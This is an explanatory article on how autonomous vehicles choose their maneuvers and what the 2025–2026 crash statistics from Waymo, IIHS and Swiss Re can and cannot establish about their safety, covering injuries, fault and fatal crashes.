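# What crash and safety statistics can and cannot establish about autonomous vehicle decisions

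## How does an autonomous vehicle decide, and what does a crash rate count?

An autonomous vehicle does all the driving itself within set conditions, with no human driver ready to take over. SAE, a standards body for the vehicle industry, classifies this as Level 4 automation. A Level 2 system can steer and brake at the same time but needs a driver who watches the road throughout. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, its term for miles with no human driver in the vehicle.

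Operators, insurers and regulators judge autonomous vehicles mainly by their crash rate, which is the number of crashes of a defined kind divided by the miles driven. They compare this rate with an estimate for human drivers on comparable roads. The rate describes outcomes. The vehicle's software contributes to those outcomes by repeatedly choosing one of several possible movements during a trip.

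### Past a parked van

Suppose a delivery van is stopped at the kerb just before a crosswalk, blocking the view of the crosswalk's near end. An autonomous vehicle comes up behind the van and has to get past. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into perception, planning and control. Many engineers treat prediction as a separate stage before planning.

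Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian" or "truck". It can detect the van easily but has trouble with what is behind it, especially in the dark. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) imagine a vehicle that nearly hits a half-visible object near a crosswalk at night. The vehicle responds late because its software cannot confidently class the object as a pedestrian, a stationary object or something else.

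Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The simplest method assumes that every object keeps its present speed and direction, so it predicts that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will stay there. It makes no prediction for a pedestrian hidden behind the van unless the developers have provided for people the sensors cannot see.

The planner generates candidate paths and picks one. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, as one component of a larger system. PDM-Closed generates fifteen candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, with three positions: the centre of the lane and one metre to either side. Beside the van, the candidates range from creeping to driving normally, and from keeping close to swinging wide. PDM-Closed simulates each candidate against the predicted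 traffic and scores it.

Control converts the chosen path into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data, and the path may change if a shoe appears beyond the van's bumper.

Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that an autonomous vehicle makes a sequence of choices from incomplete information, and that each choice only changes the probabilities of what happens next. The essay therefore objects to treating these vehicles as if they faced the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to sacrifice in a single choice with certain results. In the mathematics Roff describes, a policy is a mapping from the system's beliefs about its surroundings to its actions. Similarly, a vehicle's driving policy is the mapping from the situations it meets to what it does in them. Its decision structure is everything that produces that policy,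 from the perception software to the developers' earlier choices.

### How a planner scores a path

To rank its candidates, a planner commonly gives each one a cost and takes the cheapest. A simple cost function for the van might be:

cost = (w₁ × collision risk) + (w₂ × delay) + (w₃ × discomfort) + (w₄ × rule-breaking)

Each w is a weight that sets how much one unit of its term counts relative to the others. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a planner that uses a similar sum, with terms for path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and traffic rules.

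In an invented example, the weights are 10,000 on the probability of a collision, 1 on each second of delay, 1 on each unit of discomfort and 3 on crossing the centre line.

| Way past the van | Collision probability | Delay (seconds) | Discomfort | Crosses centre line | Cost | Cost if delay counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, stay in lane | 0.0020 | 0 | 0 | no | 20 | 20 |
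| Slow to a crawl, stay in lane | 0.0002 | 4 | 1 | no | 7 | 11 |
| Slow a little, swing wide | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | 9.5 | 10.5 |

With the original weights, the vehicle slows to a crawl. If the developers double the weight on delay, it swings across the centre line. If they keep the original delay weight but cut the collision weight to 1,000, the penalties become 2, 5.2 and 5, and the vehicle drives past at full speed.

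Papers on research planners publish weights of this kind, so readers can calculate how the planners trade one goal against another. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) gives a collision a weight of 100, poor clearance 10, and progress and comfort 1 each. Its planner averages the weighted score over the possible movements of the traffic and counts 50 metres of progress as one unit, so a one per cent chance of a collision cancels out 50 metres of progress. The collision penalty is the same for a scrape as for a full-speed impact.

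Other designs limit which terms can be traded off against each other. Le Large and colleagues first multiply together three scores, for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable surface and not driving against traffic. A zero on any of them rules out the path, however quick or smooth it is. Only then do they apply weights, of 7 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a threshold at a 5 per cent probability of collision. Paths below it receive an adjustable penalty, and paths above it receive a very large fixed one.

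A cost function can also weigh a collision by who or what the vehicle might hit. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) describes risk maps that penalise a collision with a human more heavily than one with a vehicle. Setting these penalties is a judgment about values as much as about engineering, and so is deciding how heavily to penalise a second's delay. Roff thinks it is absurd to place a moral obligation on the car, but not to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

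### Learned planners and remote assistance

Some planners contain no formula of this sort. A learned planner is a neural network that its developers adjust until it drives well. In imitation learning, they adjust it to reproduce recorded driving, so it passes a parked van more or less as the recorded drivers did. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and a reward function scores the results. Tian and colleagues list safety, efficiency and compliance with driving norms as typical grounds for reward. Trade-offs among these goals shape the network during training, but a reader can't look up in the finished network's code how much weight it gives to a second of delay.

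An end-to-end planner also handles perception, using one learned system to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. Le Large and colleagues consider learned planners better than rule-based ones at adapting to complex traffic, but the learned planners' decision-making cannot be inspected directly, which makes their output hard to interpret or verify. Many developers therefore add fixed checks at the end. *Mosaic* runs a rule-based planner beside a learned one, rejects any path that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, and picks the better of the remaining paths. In simulated traffic, each planner alone had 25 at-fault collisions, and the combination had 16.

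Waymo's system is learned, though the old stages are still visible in it. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model with two main parts: an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions, and a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, for scenes that need more interpretation. A further component then produces driving actions alongside predictions of what other road users will do, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026).

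In uncommon situations, a Waymo vehicle can contact a human agent, who provides information to help it interpret its surroundings. Waymo calls this remote assistance and, citing a third-party audit, says the vehicle remains autonomous. In remote operation, by contrast, a person drives the vehicle from a distance. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has reported a crash to the federal regulator as a remote-operator collision. A crash rate for the whole fleet covers the software and its human helpers together. For example, if an agent tells a vehicle that a van is unloading and will not move, the miles that follow count the same as any others.

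### What goes into a crash rate

The numerator of a crash rate is easy to get wrong because police statistics often give the number of crashes, whereas a company knows how many of its own vehicles crashed. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Comparing a company's crashed-vehicle rate with the crash rate would, in this example, make the company look twice as dangerous as it is. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo uses crashed vehicles on both sides of its comparison.

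It counts a crash whoever was at fault, and grades it by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its own vehicle. The main severity classes are these:

| Class | What puts a crash in it | Correction to the human figure for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Someone suffers, or allegedly suffers, an injury of any severity | Yes, for an estimated 32% that police never record |
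| Airbag deployment | An airbag fires in any vehicle involved | None |
| Serious injury or worse | The police report lists an incapacitating injury or a death | None |

The last class uses KABCO, the letter scale on American police reports, where "A" means an incapacitating injury and "K" means a death. The airbag class has an advantage over the other two because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the vehicle, and driverless taxis often travel empty between riders.

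The human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and official estimates of miles travelled. It covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary considerably within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its vehicles drive most. The benchmark is an average over all drivers on those roads, including drunk and distracted ones, so it is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would set.

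Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that federal law obliges it to file. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It binds the companies it names, and it covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. For an autonomous vehicle, the company has five days to report a crash that

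- kills anyone or sends anyone to hospital,
- involves a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user,
- sets off an airbag, or
- leaves a vehicle in need of a tow.

The company must report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. It must also report crashes with less damage if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

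The order's definition of a crash is broader than the one used for the crash rate. Under the order, a vehicle is involved in a crash if its braking or steering contributed to somebody else's collision, even if it touched nothing. Police data do not list vehicles that made no contact, so Waymo omits such events to keep its rate comparable with rates based on those data. Suppose the vehicle swings wide around the van and an oncoming cyclist swerves into a parked car. If anyone alleges that the manoeuvre contributed, the company must report the crash to NHTSA but does not count it in the rate.

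NHTSA's Standing General Order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so the counts on the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page are not adjusted for mileage and cannot by themselves give a crash rate. Waymo publishes its own mileage voluntarily. In May 2026, after public comment, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form while it plans a rulemaking to turn it into a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects proposals to collect fleet mileage and near-misses. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects that NHTSA did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparison.

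### Frequency, conduct and reasons

A vehicle that passes the van at full speed while the crosswalk happens to be empty generates no report, and its miles improve the rate. Whether it drove well is a separate matter, and three questions need to be kept apart here:

- How often does harm occur?
- What would the vehicle do in a given situation, for instance if a child stepped out from behind the van?
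- Why would it do that?

A crash rate directly measures how often harm occurs. A vehicle's driving policy determines what it would do, and its decision structure explains why. A vehicle may slow beside a van because its developers allowed for people hidden from view, because they gave little weight to avoiding delay, or because its perception software misclassified the van as about to pull out.

Regulators have begun to consider vehicles' conduct separately from crashes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them. The plan followed repeated failures to slow or stop for school buses and a recall of thousands of Waymo vehicles after some had driven through construction zones at speed. An inspector can recognise either fault even when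 nobody is hurt. The reasons behind vehicles' decisions have also drawn some attention. Waymo published the account of its model's architecture after a few incidents in which pets died, and *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presents this as a second way to build trust, alongside the statistics.

Waymo argues that its vehicles are safe enough in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not treat its crash figures as proof of this. But it does infer from them that its vehicles can handle many of the hard situations human drivers face, because otherwise their crash rate would not be so much lower than that of humans. The dispute is over whether crash rates also establish what a vehicle would do in a given situation and why it would do it.

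## What do the crash statistics of 2025 and 2026 show?

Waymo has the longest public record of driverless mileage, and most of the analysis of that record comes from the company itself. On its Safety Impact Hub, Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million rider-only miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (55 fewer).

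### Waymo's own figures

The counts behind these statements follow from the percentages. The exact reduction in injury crashes is 82.12 per cent, so 841 must be 82.12 per cent of the expected number:

expected crashes = 841 ÷ 0.8212 ≈ 1,024

observed crashes ≈ 1,024 − 841 = 183

The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
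|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals show how much each result could vary by chance alone. They are based on a Poisson model of Waymo's crashes, the standard model for rare, independent events, and on the assumption that the human benchmark is exact. That assumption has little effect, because in Waymo's own simulation, increasing human mileage beyond about 100 million miles barely changed the interval. But the intervals don't account for mistakes in how Waymo built the benchmark, which could be much larger than the random error.

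The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The reduction is proportionally smaller for front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Waymo had 88 of these that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected, and they now make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

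Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave the same percentage after 220 million. Both figures are cumulative, so a small recent change would hardly show in them.

### Two earlier studies

Waymo's method has been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of them. Waymo's summary of the paper reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The hub's figures, which cover almost five times the mileage, are close to these.

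A finding of "not significantly worse" establishes little about the rarer crash types. Even over 271 million miles, Waymo had only 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. The human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. According to the summary that Human Progress reprinted, Waymo had nine property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, a reduction of 88 per cent, and two bodily injury claims where human drivers would have had 26, a reduction of 92 per cent. Both injury claims were still open at the time, and because there were only two, the true reduction in injury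 claims could plausibly be as low as 72 per cent.

Unlike the hub, the Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, because some of the human crash rate comes from older cars without automatic emergency braking or lane-keeping systems. Waymo (2024) reports that the reductions were only slightly smaller in this comparison, at 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for injury.

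### The insurers' study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It had to deal with mismatched records, because until mid-2025 autonomous vehicle companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported.

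The researchers merged duplicates among 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the incident happened off the public road, was not really a crash, or happened while a human was driving. They then read the narratives of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the cost of the vehicle's sensors and the company name on its side. They judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain and then left the scene, but always counted the crash if an airbag had deployed. Two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case where this didn't happen.

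They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Waymo vehicles with no human driver were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes, over about 50 million miles. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same urban areas and exclude freeways.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
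| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hits another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

A ratio of 0.32 means a crash rate 68 per cent lower than human drivers'. Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of others 91 per cent less often. The estimate that other drivers ran into them 40 per cent less often is much less certain, because its interval just includes 1, or no difference. The cyclist row is based on three crashes and is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. It does not contradict the 86 per cent reduction on Waymo's hub, which covers over five times the mileage and counts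 only crashes with injuries.

The 68 per cent depends quite a lot on the researchers' judgment about which crashes to exclude as minor. The sample had 372 driverless Waymo crashes before those exclusions. Counting them all would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human rate, but most of them were very slight. Across all companies, police had some involvement in 16 per cent of the excluded crashes, according to the federal data. Adding back that share of Waymo's excluded crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 per cent below the human rate.

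The companies also write the narratives in the crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify federal crash reports from every operator in the same way. The model classified 18 per cent of the crashes with an airbag deployment as too minor to report, in each case because the narrative left out the airbag. The IIHS researchers could avoid that error by reading the separate airbag entry in the data, but they had no similar way to correct for vague descriptions of damage. Their analysis is independent of Waymo, but it relies on the company's crash reports and driverless mileage.

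### Why San Francisco comes out so differently

The two sources disagree sharply about some cities.

| City | Waymo miles to June 2026 (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) | Difference in all police-reportable crashes (IIHS, to 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% lower |
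| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not studied |

IIHS's Austin data covered two Waymo crashes in about half a million miles. Teoh told ABC7 San Francisco that this was too little data for an accurate comparison (*Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

Waymo reports its largest reduction in San Francisco, where IIHS reports one of its smallest. Waymo's own injury rate varies little from city to city, but its human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Most of the variation in Waymo's percentage reductions therefore comes from the estimate for human drivers.

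Waymo's and IIHS's benchmarks are meant to describe the same human driving, but Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times IIHS's 1.28. Waymo's is higher partly because it gives extra weight to dense districts, which have more crashes, and adjusts for unreported injuries. IIHS made neither adjustment and used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, even though Waymo then operated roughly within San Francisco County.

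The result also depends on which types of crash are counted. Waymo's release notes (2025) point out that California's police records miss many crashes that cause only property damage. The IIHS counts are consistent with this, since injury crashes make up 53 per cent of police-reported crashes in the San Francisco area and only 29 per cent in Phoenix, though Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting may explain part of the gap. If minor human crashes are missing from the Californian records, the recorded human crash rate is too low and the 35 per cent figure understates Waymo's advantage. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures show a 76 per cent reduction in San Francisco, based on only five Waymo crashes.

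### Unreported crashes, empty cars and different roads

Waymo's headline figure depends heavily on its allowance for unreported injuries, which uses a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo accepts that the true share may differ between cities. Without the allowance, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, the reduction falls from 82 to 74 per cent, and the number of crashes avoided falls from 841 to about 513. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming that each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person. "At least" is too strong, because 841 is a central estimate and relies on this allowance.

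Empty vehicles also lower the injury count, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Jang found no passenger in 52 per cent of driverless crashes across all operators. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 44 per cent of those with an occupied autonomous vehicle, 14 per cent of those with an empty one, and 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Jang concludes that empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

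Waymo replies by pointing to its airbag figures, which do not depend on whether anyone is aboard. They also show an 82 per cent reduction, so empty cars can't explain most of the result, though they may still make the reduction in injury crashes look somewhat larger. If Waymo's vehicles had always carried someone, and injuries had risen as much as Jang's data suggest, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would have been 72 per cent.

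Whether to correct for empty seats depends on the purpose of the comparison. Empty seats distort a measure of how well the vehicle drives, but they do reduce injuries on the road, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. Extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel out that benefit.

A harsher test compares Waymo's injury rates from the hub with IIHS's human rates, which are not adjusted for unreported crashes or weighted towards busy districts. The two sets of rates cover different periods, so this is only a rough check.

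| Assumption | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Waymo's published comparison | 82% |
| No allowance for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Waymo vehicles never empty | 72% |
| Both of these changes | 59% |
| Waymo's rates against IIHS's human rates, by city | 48% (San Francisco) to 64% (Austin) |

Neither source could completely match the conditions in which Waymo's cars and human drivers were driving. Both exclude freeways, but in the IIHS study nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower roads should be milder. However, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and driving late at night is generally riskier. The researchers did not have the figures for human mileage by speed limit and by hour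 that they needed to correct for these differences.

### Which human driver?

Streetsblog USA (2026) welcomed the IIHS findings but called the bar set by human drivers "way too low". Teoh and colleagues similarly argue that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a vehicle safe. They consider it legitimate to compare a vehicle with how people actually drive and, as a separate question, with how well a person could drive.

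Waymo gives a practical reason for using the average. Calculating a crash rate for drunk drivers requires both the number of crashes they have and the number of miles they drive. Police can record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover. The same problem affects any attempt to isolate attentive drivers, since a person may be attentive for one mile and looking at a phone in the next.

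A taxi service can also naturally be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted this comparison in San Francisco, using data on human ride-hail driving that came partly from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. At that point Waymo had reported only about one million driverless miles to the Californian regulator, and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Waymo says there is still no public source of crashes and mileage for ride-hail drivers that covers a wide range of outcomes.

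To match Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, sober and attentive drivers would need a crash rate less than a fifth of the average in Waymo's human benchmark. That would be hard even for very careful drivers, because other people still hit them. Using IIHS's lower human rates, they would need only half the average rate, which is much easier to imagine. The figures strongly support the claim that Waymo is safer than the average driver, but don't establish whether it is safer than a good one.

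### Should crashes count if someone else was to blame?

All the rates above include crashes that other people caused. Some of Waymo's supporters want to count only crashes that were the Waymo vehicle's fault. They argue that a company's reputation should not suffer for other drivers' mistakes, and that the vehicle's sensors record enough to show who was at fault.

*Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* argues against relying on such a filter. Its author, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for almost 30 years, imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect, so they keep running into it. The robotaxi might be blameless every time and still have twice the human crash rate, and its passengers would be hurt just as much as if it were at fault.

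Koopman also has practical objections: the company holds the data and has an incentive to blame others, court cases take years, and a settlement can leave fault undecided. In one case, a robotaxi turned left in front of an oncoming car that was speeding, and a person in each vehicle was injured. The company put most of the fault on the other driver, but turning there was still a bad decision. Koopman would keep two separate measures, one of harm per mile regardless of blame and one of at-fault crashes with transparent, independent review.

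Waymo's record so far does not suggest that its vehicles provoke rear-end crashes as the imagined robotaxi does. If they did, other drivers should hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars. IIHS estimates that other drivers hit them 40 per cent less often, and although the interval is wide, it nearly rules out any increase. Waymo's hub also shows 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, including those in which the Waymo vehicle hit the car ahead.

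Waymo and IIHS count every crash, regardless of fault, and Waymo would probably look better if they counted only the crashes each driver caused. The IIHS researchers thought Waymo's vehicle was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. They did not judge the human crashes in the same way, so there is no human figure to compare with those 10. The Swiss Re study comes closest to a fault-based comparison, since people usually claim against the driver they hold responsible, and it found one of the largest reductions.

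### Waymo and the other robotaxis

In January 2026 Bloomberg published "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers", by the transport writer David Zipper. He compared deaths per mile and argued that robotaxis make mistakes a person would not, such as driving into floodwater or through an active crime scene. He also quoted a researcher, Henry Liu, who thought Waymo's numbers looked promising but had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and said the raw data were unavailable.

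The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Zipper had blurred the difference between Waymo and robotaxis in general. Cities are usually deciding whether to admit Waymo, and there is plenty of evidence about Waymo. The article's author, who disclosed that a spouse works at Google, noted that anyone can download the crash data. The article showed that Zipper had compared human deaths per mile with Waymo's involvements in fatal crashes per mile, which makes Waymo look worse, and added that there were too few deaths to settle the matter either way. The author also asked how often the unusual mistakes happen compared with the mistakes that people make and Waymo's vehicles do not.

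The Argument has the better case on injuries. Liu's complaint had some merit in January, when Waymo's own researchers had done most of the analysis. Timothy Lee of the newsletter *Understanding AI*, whom The Argument consulted, agreed that outside research would be more credible but said that nobody else had done it. IIHS did an outside study six months later and reached a similar result. That study does not address the objection about strange mistakes, most of which cause no crash. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, raised the same objection to the study with ABC7 San Francisco, citing a traffic jam of Waymo vehicles on the Fourth of July.

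Zipper's headline is accurate for every company except Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that it is impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash without mileage data. The institute found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including some with a human supervisor aboard. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path.

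Tesla has no separate entry in the IIHS data, which end in December 2024, and Lee considers Waymo clearly more open than Tesla.

Jang's method needs no mileage data because it compares how crashes divide into types. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the figure is 14, with an interval from 0 to 45, so the other companies' vehicles also seem to be the ones struck in most of their rear-end crashes. But a company's vehicles could fit that pattern and still crash far more often than human drivers do.

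The evidence of a reduction in harm is strong for one company, Waymo, on ordinary streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its vehicles there have been in roughly 50% to 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average local driver, depending mostly on how one estimates the human rate. For Atlanta, the only comparison is Waymo's own, which covers 8.6 million miles. Waymo also carries passengers in Houston, Dallas and Nashville, but its published comparison does not yet include those cities, and it has too few freeway miles for a separate result.

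## How far does a good record reach to deaths and to new software?

Waymo's injury figures rest on 183 crashes, enough to show a large difference from human drivers. Deaths are far rarer than injury crashes. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites NHTSA figures of 1.19 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2024, while Waymo's human benchmark is 377 injury crashes over the same distance. A fleet's record can therefore show a low injury rate long before it can show much about deaths, and the software will have changed many times before there is enough data on deaths.

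### What a death-free record would rule out

Suppose that a fleet drives n miles and that fatal crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The expected number of fatal crashes is then λn, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of having exactly k of them:

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k ÷ k!

For k = 0 this is simply e^(−λn). The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

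e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

When no events have been observed, statisticians estimate the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate by dividing 3 by the number of miles driven, a shortcut called the rule of three. If nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo vehicle over 271.3 million miles, the limit would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, just below the national rate of 1.19. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be compatible with a death rate anywhere from near zero to almost the national average.

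Each fatal crash raises the limit, and with it the mileage needed to get below the national rate.

| Fatal crashes | Upper limit on the expected number | Upper limit per 100 million miles, after 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.19 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 252 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 399 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 529 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 652 |

The national rate is only a rough comparison here because it measures deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, reports that American vehicles were in fatal crashes once every 65 million miles in 2009, or about 1.5 times per 100 million miles.

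The national rate also includes rural highways and freeways, which Waymo's published comparison leaves out. Lower speeds make crashes on city streets more survivable, but cities have more pedestrians at risk. Severe crash rates differ a lot even between cities. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or a death is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes in the areas where it drives, but does not yet report its own results against it because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

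### The fatal crashes so far

Waymo's record includes deaths. The first fatal crash happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an empty Waymo vehicle had stopped at a red light, with another car behind it, when an SUV ran into them at high speed. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five.

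In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle that was turning into a parking lot. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, the collision threw the rider into the path of another car, and the rider died in hospital. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes Brad Templeton, a columnist and former Waymo adviser, as saying Waymo was "apparently not at fault".

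Waymo's Safety Impact Hub has no separate count of fatal crashes, but includes them among crashes with a serious injury or worse. Waymo had three of those by the end of June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. So the fleet had been in two fatal crashes, or at most three, on the streets the hub covers, unless police reports that Waymo has not yet obtained add to the number.

Those figures do not include a later death in Dallas. On the night of 7 August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, identifies the car as an SUV. In all three known cases, either someone else's collision came first or someone else ran into the Waymo vehicle.

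Waymo has had so few fatal crashes that its comparison with human drivers can reverse just because the fleet drives more miles. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, who divided about 127 million miles by two fatal crashes. He got one crash per 64 million miles, which looked worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million, though it was about average compared with Goodall's figure for vehicles. By June 2026 the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles with the same two crashes, or one per 136 million, which looks much better than the national death rate. The 95% interval for this later figure runs from less than a tenth of the national death rate to more than twice it.

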